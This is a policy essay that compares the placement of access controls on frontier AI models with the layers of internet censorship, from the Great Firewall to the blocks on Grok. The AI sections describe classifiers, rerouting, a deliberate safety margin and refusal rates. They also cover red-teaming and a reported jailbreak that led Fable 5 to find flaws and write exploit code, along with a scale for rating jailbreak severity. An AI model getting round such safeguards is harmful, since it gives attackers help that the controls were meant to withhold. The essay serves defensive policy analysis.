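# Where to place access controls on frontier AI: lessons from the layers of internet censorship

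## What an enforcement point is, and how a request travels

An enforcement point is a place on the route between a user and an online service where someone can allow, refuse or alter a request. Examples include a school's web filter, the equipment through which foreign traffic enters a country, and the login check on a company's own servers. Researchers were already discussing national censorship in the mid-1990s, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert et al., 2025). Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now face a similar choice about where to place controls, because they want to block some people, or some uses, from their models' capabilities.

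In cybersecurity, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who want to break in. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the public version to reviewing and patching code, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). That version blocks requests for exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. Two months later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for offensive security testing, and offered it first to a limited number of customers, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported. Someone has to apply limits like these, whether on the developer's servers, at a cloud company that offers the model, at the customer's office, in an application or on a device.

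Internet engineers have a vocabulary for this kind of choice. Much of it comes from two papers in the Requests for Comments (RFC) series, a numbered series of technical documents. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (RFC 7754; Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) compares ways of blocking. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (RFC 9505; Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes what censors do. Both are informational and set no standard.

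### The route of a web request

Suppose someone in an office opens a page at example.com. The browser first looks up the numeric address for that name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connects to that address and sends its request. The request travels over the office network to the internet provider and, if the server is abroad, crosses an international gateway before it reaches the server. The reply may return by a different path.

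Barnes and colleagues count eight ways to make a request fail. Three work at the ends of the route, by preventing the device from querying the directory, preventing it from sending the request, or preventing the server from answering. Four work in the network, where an operator can intercept the directory query, the directory's answer, the page request or the page itself. The last works in the directory, where the operator can withhold the correct address. Hardly anyone can use all eight. A user or a web company usually controls only its own hardware and software. An internet provider controls its network and its directory servers but usually not its customers' devices. Employers tend to control both a network and the devices on it, and governments have to make arrangements with whoever operates the equipment in their territory.

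HTTPS encrypts web traffic so that the provider, and anyone else between the user and the site, can't read the page address or the contents. The provider can still see the numeric addresses at both ends and the size and timing of the packets. In most cases it can also see the site's name, because the browser usually sends it unencrypted while setting up the connection, in a field called Server Name Indication. The provider can therefore usually tell which site a customer visits, but not which page. It can also block one site on a shared server without blocking the others, at least until browsers and servers encrypt that field too, which engineers are working on.

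### The route of an AI prompt

A prompt to a hosted AI model crosses the same networks, and to an internet provider it looks like any other encrypted connection. The stops that matter for AI come mostly at the level of accounts and software. Anthropic describes one such route in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant:

1. A programmer types a request into the application on their own machine.
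2. The application sends it to a gateway that the employer runs, with a credential that identifies the programmer.
3. The gateway checks the credential, applies the employer's rules on access and budgets, and forwards the request under a different credential, which belongs to the organisation and which all forwarded traffic shares.
4. The request arrives either at Anthropic's own servers or at a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and goes to the model.

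An application programming interface (API) is the channel through which other software sends requests. The developer's API gateway is the set of its own servers that authenticate each request and pass it to the model. A cloud host is a company that offers a developer's model through its own cloud service, or rents out the computers on which models run. An enterprise customer is an organisation that buys access to a model for its own staff or members, such as the employer whose gateway is mentioned above. An application platform is a product or marketplace through which people use a model that another company made.

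A model can be available through several of these routes. OpenAI planned to offer Astra through its ChatGPT subscriptions, its API, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon's Bedrock service. So a rule applied at one of the four covers the others only if someone applies it there too.

Prompts differ from web pages in the information available at each stop along the way. Encryption protects the prompt between stops, but each stop decrypts it and can check the text. Later stops receive less information about the person. After the employer's gateway, the credential identifies an organisation rather than an individual.

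The text may also never reach the developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon's cloud division keeps all traffic to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, with an exception until the end of 2026 for some eligible customers. Amazon's reviewers may read what is flagged by a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags those that look dangerous. AWS's *Data retention* adds that the model's developer requires this review as a condition of access and receives none of the content. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon to review traffic on this route.

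Some prompts do not take this route. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, so a prompt to a copy on a laptop never has to leave the laptop.

### Three steps in every block

Hall and colleagues divide censorship into prescription (deciding what to block), identification (recognising it in passing traffic) and interference (stopping or impairing it). In a typical web block, a ministry puts a site on a list, and the internet provider's equipment looks for the site's name as connections open and drops those that match.

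The same three steps describe an AI refusal fairly well. OpenAI decides that ordinary users may not have exploits. Safety training and classifiers pick out requests for them. Then the user gets a warning, a refusal, or sometimes a harmless substitute. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. With default settings, the system either flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declines and offers something like a scanner for vulnerable versions. Interference can also be milder than a refusal. Wendzel and colleagues list four things a censor can do: eliminate content, prevent access to it, slow the connection down, or merely monitor its users.

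Different parties can carry out different steps. For example, Anthropic sets the condition for its review requirement on Bedrock, and Amazon does the recognising. Governments that order internet providers to block sites divide the work in much the same way. Barnes and colleagues warn that each translation, from a purpose to a law to a regulation to a machine's settings, can introduce unintended consequences.

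Most of the errors that users notice come from identification. Overblocking means blocking legitimate users or content along with the target. Wendzel and colleagues call the opposite error, missing part of the target, underblocking. AI developers already have an overblocking problem. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many professional cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

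### Points of control and their AI counterparts

Hall and colleagues name eight points where censors can intervene, and note that the list is incomplete. The right-hand column below shows a possible AI counterpart for each.

| Point of control | What a censor can do there | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Internet backbone, including border gateways and exchange points | Filter traffic into and out of a region; a border gateway misses traffic inside it | Developer's API gateway |
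| Internet service providers | Filter the domestic and foreign traffic of all their customers | Cloud host |
| Institutions such as companies, schools and internet cafes | Filter their own networks, for a government or for their own reasons | Enterprise customer |
| Content distribution networks, which keep copies of content near users | Interfere with the nearby copy | None |
| Certificate authorities, which vouch for a site's identity | Force them to issue false certificates, which permit interception, or to revoke real ones | None |
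| Services | Press or legally require an application provider to withhold content | Application platform |
| Content sites | Use the site's own moderation against posts and accounts | Application platform |
| Personal devices | Require filtering software on the device | Model that runs on the device |

The pairing is a hypothesis that holds only if the paired points resemble each other in what they reach, what they miss and what they block by mistake. There are reasons to doubt that they do. A great deal of traffic has to cross both a border filter and an API gateway, but the border filter sits in the middle of the route and works without the consent of either end. The API gateway is the far end, where the service's owner can decline to answer. Barnes and colleagues think the ends are the better place to block.

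The cloud host is also an imperfect match for the internet provider, because it runs the service rather than carrying traffic to it. In that respect it looks more like a content distribution network. The closest equivalent in AI to a certificate authority may be the outside firms that verify customers' identities for developers, though these firms vouch for the user rather than the site.

### Four criteria, and what they leave uncovered

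To compare one enforcement point with another, Barnes and colleagues use four criteria.

- Scope is the set of machines and users that a block affects. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to cut off YouTube inside Pakistan with false routing information, which leaked abroad and took YouTube offline worldwide for about two hours.
- Granularity is how finely a control can separate what it should block from what it should not. Officials who seize a domain name because of one illegal web page also cut off the email under that name.
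- Efficacy depends on how hard the block is to avoid. A blocked site can move to a new numeric address and change a single directory record.
- Security concerns the damage to systems that people rely on for trust. A company firewall that decrypts staff traffic could also show its administrator an employee's bank account.

We can use scope and efficacy to define two narrower terms. An enforcement point's coverage is the set of users and requests that pass through it. Its blind spot is the set of requests that never reach it, or that pass through without the operator recognising them.

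A little notation keeps the errors apart. Let T be all the requests that a rule is meant to stop, C the requests that pass through the enforcement point, and F the requests within C that the operator flags as targets. The blind spot is then the part of T outside F:

T \ F = (T \ C) ∪ ((T ∩ C) \ F)

The term T \ C covers targets that took a route around the enforcement point. A better classifier cannot catch them, so they need a control on the other route. Anthropic's employer gateway has a small gap of this sort. It requires a person to sign in through a browser, so Anthropic advises connecting unattended automated jobs directly to the provider, and those requests bypass the employer's rules at the gateway. The other term, (T ∩ C) \ F, covers targets that passed through the enforcement point unrecognised, such as forbidden web traffic inside an encrypted tunnel. Better recognition helps with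 these, but loosening the threshold for flagging usually also increases overblocking, F \ T.

All of these sets change over time. Displacement occurs when blocked users move to another route or service, and it shrinks C after the block begins. An enforcement point can cover nearly everyone at first and considerably fewer people a year later.

### Who is asking, and what for

An identity control is a rule about who may use a model, such as a nationality, age or customer check. A use control is a rule about what a model may be used for, whoever is asking. OpenAI's ban on exploits in the public version of Astra is a use control. Its approval requirement for GPT-6 Cyber is an allowlist, a strict identity control that admits only named users or organisations.

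The terms vary in the literature. *Structured access* (2022) uses "use controls" for both kinds and gives an example that mixes them, in which a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could vet users and turn away anyone who hopes to use it that way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates them, with one policy for acceptable use cases and another for the user's identity and trustworthiness.

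Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for checking users' identity because the text of a request may not reveal how the answer will be used. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape immunity. Users can also invent a reassuring story in the prompt, or break a plainly harmful question into several innocent-looking ones. An identity document or a biosafety certificate is harder to make up. Wybitul therefore proposes refusing grey-area requests like the antibody question by default and answering them for users with the right credentials.

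Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the proposal is conceptual, and nobody had tested it as a whole. Wybitul also concedes that it ties real names to sensitive questions and could shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate. Another weakness is that a credential is better evidence of who obtained it than of who is using it.

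In practice developers combine the two kinds of control. Under Daybreak, its access programme for security work, OpenAI loosens the use control for customers who pass an identity check. Approved customers get fewer refusals from certain models, but OpenAI still forbids them to test systems without authorisation.

### One request from two people

A hospital's security engineer and a criminal might send the same request to find flaws in the software that stores the hospital's patient records. The criminal uses a rented account, meaning that somebody else signed up and passed any checks. The engineer wants to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, while the criminal wants to get in and demand a ransom. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or an attack.

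A use control cannot distinguish between the two senders. The public version of Astra permits code review, so it would probably help both. If both then asked for a working exploit, it would refuse both, and the engineer would lose a way to check whether a patch works. Any other way to distinguish between them depends on what the operator of each enforcement point can find out about the sender.

The hospital can find out the most. Its gateway can tie the request to a named member of staff, and its managers know that person's job and whether they have permission to test the records software. But this doesn't help against the criminal, whose request doesn't pass through the hospital's gateway. A control on the criminal's own device wouldn't help either, since the criminal decides what runs on it.

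OpenAI, the developer, receives both requests at its API gateway, where it can read them and compare them with earlier ones from the same account. If the hospital's staff share one credential, OpenAI can identify only the hospital, not the staff member who sent the request. For the rented account, it can identify only whoever signed up. OpenAI wrote in May that before it widens access, it needs to be surer of the user's identity, the target, and the user's permission to test that target, though it mostly has to take the customer's word about permission.

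Verification narrows the gap. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, from OpenAI, describes how an organisation such as the hospital would join. An outside firm checks that the business is what it appears to be, OpenAI makes its own assessment, and an administrator then switches on access for particular users or projects. To get fewer refusals on Astra, the hospital would need approval for Red, the stricter of the programme's two tiers. OpenAI bars approved customers from reselling or sharing their access, but it still has to detect violations. By default, it also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. That check would stop a criminal using a rented key from another network, but probably not one who sent requests through the approved customer's own network.

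If either of them goes through a cloud host or an application platform, that company holds the account details and can check the prompt, while the developer may see neither. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that OpenAI may have "less direct visibility" into the user and the purpose of a request made through a third-party platform.

Network operators can see the least about a request. An internet provider knows its own subscriber and can usually see the name of the AI service, but it cannot read the prompt. An operator at a national border can see the two numeric addresses, the service's name, and the size and timing of the packets. With only that information, the operator would see the engineer and the criminal as two customers of the same company. A censor who wanted to stop the criminal there would also have to cut off the hospital, unless the two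 connected from different places.

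## Filtering at the national border

A government that controls the gateways between its country and the rest of the internet can inspect whatever enters or leaves. China runs the largest filter of this kind, the Great Firewall, which its government conceived in the late 1990s. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a centrally managed set of inspection devices spread across the networks at China's border.

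### How the Great Firewall stops a connection

Suppose someone in Shanghai tries to open hrw.org, the website of Human Rights Watch.

1. The browser sends a DNS lookup abroad. A device at the border recognises the name and sends back a forged answer. The genuine answer still arrives, but the device is usually closer to the user, so the forgery gets there first and the browser uses it.
2. If the browser obtains the right address anyway, it starts to open a connection to the server. The firewall keeps a record of the connection from its first packet.
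3. The browser then sends the site's name. On an unencrypted connection the name is in the "Host" line of the request. On an encrypted one it is in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field, usually still readable.
4. If the name is on the blocklist, the firewall sends three forged reset packets to the browser and three to the server. A reset packet normally tells one computer that the other has stopped sending, so both ends hang up.
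5. For about 90 seconds, the firewall also interrupts new connections from the same user to the same port on the same server, whatever they contain. For roughly a thousand domains, Hoang and colleagues found that it silently drops such traffic for up to 350 seconds.

The forged addresses in the first step are real ones that belong to someone else. Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, found that most pointed to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox. Anyone outside China can observe this step. Hall and colleagues suggest sending a lookup to an address in China where no computer is listening. The lookup gets a forged answer if the name is censored and no reply otherwise.

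Even when traffic crosses the censor's own equipment, forging packets has an advantage over dropping them, because the devices can work on a copy of the traffic while the original packets travel on at full speed. Dropping packets means checking each one almost in real time. China also drops packets, mostly by numeric address, but a router can hold only a few thousand such rules, and many unrelated sites may share one address.

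### What encryption hides

On an unencrypted connection, the firewall can read the whole exchange and block a single page because of a keyword in its address. On an encrypted HTTPS connection, a censor who objects to one page has to block the whole site or let the page through. China once blocked all of GitHub, a code-sharing site, for three days because of one project hosted there.

Encrypted SNI, an early attempt to hide the site's name as well, encrypted only that field. In 2020 China responded by blocking every connection that used it. Hall and colleagues point out that this is certain to block innocuous connections too, but that a censor may accept this while few people use the method. The same response would block many more innocuous connections if most ordinary websites adopted Encrypted Client Hello, the successor to Encrypted SNI, which was not yet in wide use in 2023.

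QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, was another possible gap. Forged resets do not end an established QUIC connection. QUIC also encrypts the packet that contains the site's name, but anyone who sees that packet can work out its key. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (2025) reports that the firewall has been decrypting these packets on a large scale since April 2024 to block particular sites. The decryption takes so much computing power that the filter becomes less effective even under moderate traffic.

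A virtual private network (VPN) hides which sites a user visits, because the border devices can detect only a connection to the VPN's server. China therefore looks for the circumvention tools themselves. In a technique called active probing, the censor tries to connect to a suspicious server using the protocol of a known circumvention tool. If the server responds in that protocol, the censor blocks it.

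### How many sites it blocks, and how many by mistake

China publishes no blocklist, so researchers have to infer which sites it blocks. Hoang and colleagues tested 1.02 billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023, using their own computers on both sides of the border. Those in China were hosted by two commercial cloud companies. From outside China, they sent the first packet of a connection and then, without waiting for a reply, a request naming the site being tested. This works because the firewall tolerates missing packets, probably because replies often travel by another path. The receiving computers sent nothing back, so any reset packet had to come from a device in between. Each test used its own combination of port numbers, which let the team match every reset to a name and avoid the 90-second penalty. They also ran the tests in the other direction.

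They found 943,000 registered domains that the firewall blocks over unencrypted connections and 55,000 that it blocks over encrypted ones. The larger number overstates what a user in China would notice, because browsers increasingly use encrypted connections by default and more than 98% of the names on the lists fall outside the 100,000 most popular sites. The team could classify only 79,500 of over a million blocked names by subject, because many of the sites no longer existed or had no content.

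The filters also use different lists. Among names blocked for at least three months, the team found about 7,100 on all three lists (DNS, unencrypted web and encrypted web) and more than 21,800 on the first two but not the third. A user who got the true address of one of those 21,800 sites some other way and connected over HTTPS would get past all three filters.

Hoang, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues built an earlier project, GFWatch, to test only the DNS filter (*How Great is the Great Firewall*, 2021). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that year that GFWatch had found about 311,000 blocked domains, of which about 41,000, or 13%, were blocked by mistake. Most of these mistakes came from careless pattern matching. The rule for torproject.org, the site of the Tor anonymity tool, blocked every name that ended in those letters, including mentorproject.org and ventilatorproject.org.

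By 2023 the censors had corrected nine of the ten worst rules, mainly by requiring a dot before the domain name. The 2021 error rate is therefore probably too high for the system today. But that rate includes only blocked sites that have nothing to do with a rule's target. It leaves out harmless pages on sites the censor meant to block, and HTTPS makes this overblocking harder to avoid.

### What crosses the border, and what does not

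In principle, a filter at the national border covers all traffic between the country and the rest of the world, whatever provider or device people use. No single school, employer or domestic provider can filter as much of that traffic.

The biggest limitation of border filtering is that it misses traffic that stays inside the country. A message between two people in Beijing on a Chinese app never passes a border device, so China needs other controls for it. *The Locknet* (Edelson, 2025) describes border filtering as one of three parts of the Chinese system. The other two are that domestic companies such as WeChat and Weibo censor their own services at the government's direction, and that people and companies that break the rules face fines, interrogation or jail. Some network filtering also happens further inside the country, such as at Henan's provincial firewall.

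Filtering at the border also affects internet users in other countries. Messages between Malaysia and California can easily travel through China, and Edelson writes that the firewall censors them as it would domestic ones. GFWatch found the firewall's forged DNS answers for at least 77,000 sites in the records of DNS providers outside China. Configuration errors can do the most damage. In January 2014, a mistake in the DNS filter directed all lookups passing through the firewall to a single domain. Hall and colleagues say this may have caused the largest internet outage in history.

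### Pakistan's block on YouTube

Pakistan Telecom's 2008 block on YouTube leaked abroad through routing rather than DNS. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to neighbouring networks which numeric addresses they can deliver traffic to, and those networks pass the information on. The system relied largely on trust between networks. When the Pakistani government asked Pakistan Telecom to censor YouTube, the company changed its routes for YouTube's addresses.

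The change would have worked as intended if it had stayed within Pakistan. But Pakistan Telecom also announced the new routes to the larger networks that connected it to the rest of the world. Those networks passed the routes on, and YouTube traffic from around the world began to flow to Pakistan Telecom, which could not deliver it.

Pakistan Telecom targeted the right website, unlike the Chinese rule that caught mentorproject.org, but it also cut off people outside Pakistan. A more precise blocklist would not have helped, because nothing effectively stopped the route announcement from spreading past the border. Hall and colleagues record that the problem recurred when internet providers in Myanmar in 2021 and in Russia in 2022 tried to take over the routes for the same block of Twitter addresses.

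### Blocking foreign chatbots

States have used the same tools against AI services. On 11 April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Around that time, Hoang and colleagues saw the firewall begin to block chat.openai.com (ChatGPT's address at the time) and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The firewall then blocked many domain names containing "GPT".

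A year later, Berger and Shavitt looked up 61 AI sites through about 125,000 DNS servers in China and concluded that China was blocking 14 of them. For nine of these, including ChatGPT and Hugging Face, 97–98% of the answers were wrong. Queries for the other five, including Meta's Llama and the image generator DreamStudio, mostly timed out. The researchers traced the timeouts to their own query system but still thought these sites were probably blocked. Claude, Google's Bard and the image generator Midjourney resolved normally.

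Hoang and colleagues see the 2023 blocks as economic protectionism, since many Chinese companies launched AI services soon afterwards. The timing fits, but a policy of protecting Chinese chatbots would probably have blocked Claude and Bard too. The DNS test may have missed some blocks. The firewall has a separate blocklist for encrypted connections, and Hoang and colleagues found about a thousand domains, mostly Google's or related to circumvention tools, that triggered the encrypted-web filter only when the request came from inside China. Berger and Shavitt sent nearly all their lookups from cloud servers in Europe and North America, and they did not test that filter. Bard could therefore have been unreachable even though its name resolved correctly. Even if a service's name is unblocked, the company may not accept users in China.

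The results show that a name-based block can target a single service and vary by region. China blocked ChatGPT's web address but not openai.com, OpenAI's main site. In Hong Kong and Macao, at most 0.3% of DNS servers returned wrong answers for ChatGPT.

A model is much harder to block when several sites offer it. Poe and Chatbot Arena (then at chat.lmsys.org) both let visitors use models from several companies, including OpenAI's. Berger and Shavitt suggest that this is why China blocked them too, though it left a similar site run by Vercel open. The block on Hugging Face, by contrast, cuts off every model and dataset on the site, whatever the censor's objection was. It also doesn't affect copies of open-weight models already in the country.

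Russia filters mainly through equipment installed at internet providers, and Berger and Shavitt found no nationwide DNS block there on any of the 61 sites. TransTeleCom, one of the largest providers, and the Russian university network blocked Llama's address on some of their servers, while Rostelecom and other large companies did not. In some cases the blocked name was a Facebook address behind Llama's own. Russia had banned Facebook in 2022, so the blocking of Llama may have been a side effect of that ban.

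### The blocks on Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia had a narrower complaint, that people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed the next day, making them the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, demanding stronger safeguards. It said the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse, and that the block would stay until effective safeguards were in place.

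Both governments objected to the use of Grok to undress people in photographs. A network block could not target only those requests, because they go to the same server under the same domain name as requests for help with homework, and encryption hides their content. The block therefore also cut off everyone who used Grok for other purposes.

The block probably also missed some use of Grok. Grok runs inside X as well as on its own site, and people could ask it for images by tagging it in a post. To a network operator, those requests look like any other visit to X, so blocking Grok's own address doesn't stop them. The operator would have to block the whole social network.

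By the weekend of 24–25 January, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had all restored access after X agreed to introduce safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). The blocks may have helped to win that agreement, but their effect is hard to judge because there was other pressure too. Grok had restricted image generation to paying users before the first block began, and Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The governments could not have removed the images and kept the rest of Grok by filtering the network, so they needed the company to change what its servers would do.

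## The developer's API gateway

The network operators who blocked Grok could not read individual requests, but xAI could, because the encryption ends at its servers. Whoever runs a model's API gateway can read each request, see the record of the account that sent it, and check the answer before the user gets it. Developers use this position for both identity controls and use controls.

### What happens to a request

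Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, to look for flaws in some software. The checks happen roughly in this order, though some may run together and others only occasionally.

1. The gateway checks the account and its plan. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to subscribers only on paid plans, so there is usually a payment record too. This is an identity control, though a weak one, since the card may belong to someone else.
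2. It checks the region. Anthropic refuses users in places it does not support, which is also an identity control.
3. It applies usage limits. In the first week of July, for example, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. A limit on volume is neither an identity control nor a use control. It rations computing power, but it also slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts.
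4. Classifiers examine the request and the model's answer. This is a use control, and so is the model's own training to decline dangerous requests.
5. If a classifier flags something, the gateway can reroute the request to a weaker model. In most Claude applications, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who call the model through the API have to set up this fallback themselves.
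6. Anthropic can review the account later. By default it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, so that it can look for patterns that no single request would reveal. The evidence concerns use, but the usual penalty, a ban, falls on the account.

Rerouting resembles a censor slowing a connection instead of cutting it, because the user still gets some service. Anthropic tells users when rerouting happens. At the launch of Fable 5, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no rerouting.

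The review step has an exception for some business customers, whose agreements with Anthropic mean it retains none of their data. Anthropic plans to let these customers store prompts and answers on their own infrastructure and to run automated safety monitoring there.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first "Mythos"-class model for the general public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The company had at first judged a model of this class too dangerous to release. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted security partners. Anthropic thus relied on an identity control for Mythos 5 and on use controls for Fable 5.

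To prepare for attempts to get round those use controls, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Its own teams, outside firms and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. By 12 June none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic had warned that someone probably would eventually.

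At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

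The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports the administration's explanation that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

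Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other people can check it fairly easily because they can run most of those models too.

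The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud hosts to follow. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other jailbreaks. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

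#### Why everyone lost access

The government was worried about a particular use of the model, but it responded by restricting who could access it. Anthropic eventually addressed the concern by tightening its controls on use for Americans and foreigners alike.

In the notation introduced earlier, T was every request from a foreign national, and C was everything that passed through Anthropic's gateway. Anthropic had the full text of every prompt, but the text doesn't reveal the writer's nationality, so the only way to be sure of blocking all of T was to flag all of C. The overblocking, F \ T, was therefore every request from an American. A censor who objects to one page on an encrypted site has the same problem, because encryption hides the page's address.

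Checking identity documents at sign-up would have helped only partly. Anthropic now asks some users for a government photo ID, but it accepts driving licences, and an American licence usually doesn't state the holder's nationality. Where a company buys access for its staff, the gateway may be able to identify only the company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that both developers and their customers need to consider whether they should have internal controls for checking users' nationality.

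#### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no shared standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before someone withdraws a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since begun to draft one. Anthropic's early version rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on the basis of four scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
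- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the first score is zero, the overall rating is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, should also rate at or near zero.

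The scale depends on a judgement about what other tools can do, which changes with every release. A company assessing its own model also has a reason to judge the difference small. Under the draft, reviewers may raise the calculated rating but not lower it. This leaves less room for leniency, but it doesn't help if someone scores the first item too low.

### The safety margin

The classifiers on Fable 5 block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. The company calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any of Anthropic's earlier launches.

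To decide where the boundary should lie, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
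| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

The safety margin covers much of the third group and some of the fourth. It is meant to catch harmful requests that look almost harmless and to limit what small jailbreaks expose. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary can reach something in the margin, such as routine bug-finding, but is still some way from the dangerous material. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

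A simple decision rule helps to show when a wide margin makes sense. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that a refusal would prevent if it is, and B the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Refusing is better on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when

p > B / (B + H)

If H is 10,000 times B, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly everyone refused near that threshold would be innocent. Nobody can measure p or H precisely, so real thresholds depend on judgement, but the rule explains two of Anthropic's choices. Rerouting a request to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, which lowers B and justifies acting on requests that are less likely to be harmful. And if other models would give the same help, a refusal prevents little harm, so H is small, which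 is why Anthropic treats a flaw that any model can find differently from one that only Fable 5 can find.

Biology is the extreme case. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months, because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that its classifier was not yet precise enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, two months later, the company consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related rerouting to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted, and Anthropic conceded that Fable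 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

The Great Firewall blocked mentorproject.org because of a careless rule, while Anthropic accepted its false alarms in advance. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reduce them later, because they were frustrating paying customers.

### Identity checks and access tiers

A wide safety margin most affects people whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Developers therefore relax the use control for people who pass an identity check, as OpenAI does under Daybreak. Most users still need only an account and a means of payment to get access.

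Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company checks identity documents in "a few use cases", such as when a user wants certain capabilities or during routine account checks. The user has to photograph a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification firm, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance when a user appeals. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

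Security professionals can apply for more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work covered | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
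| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

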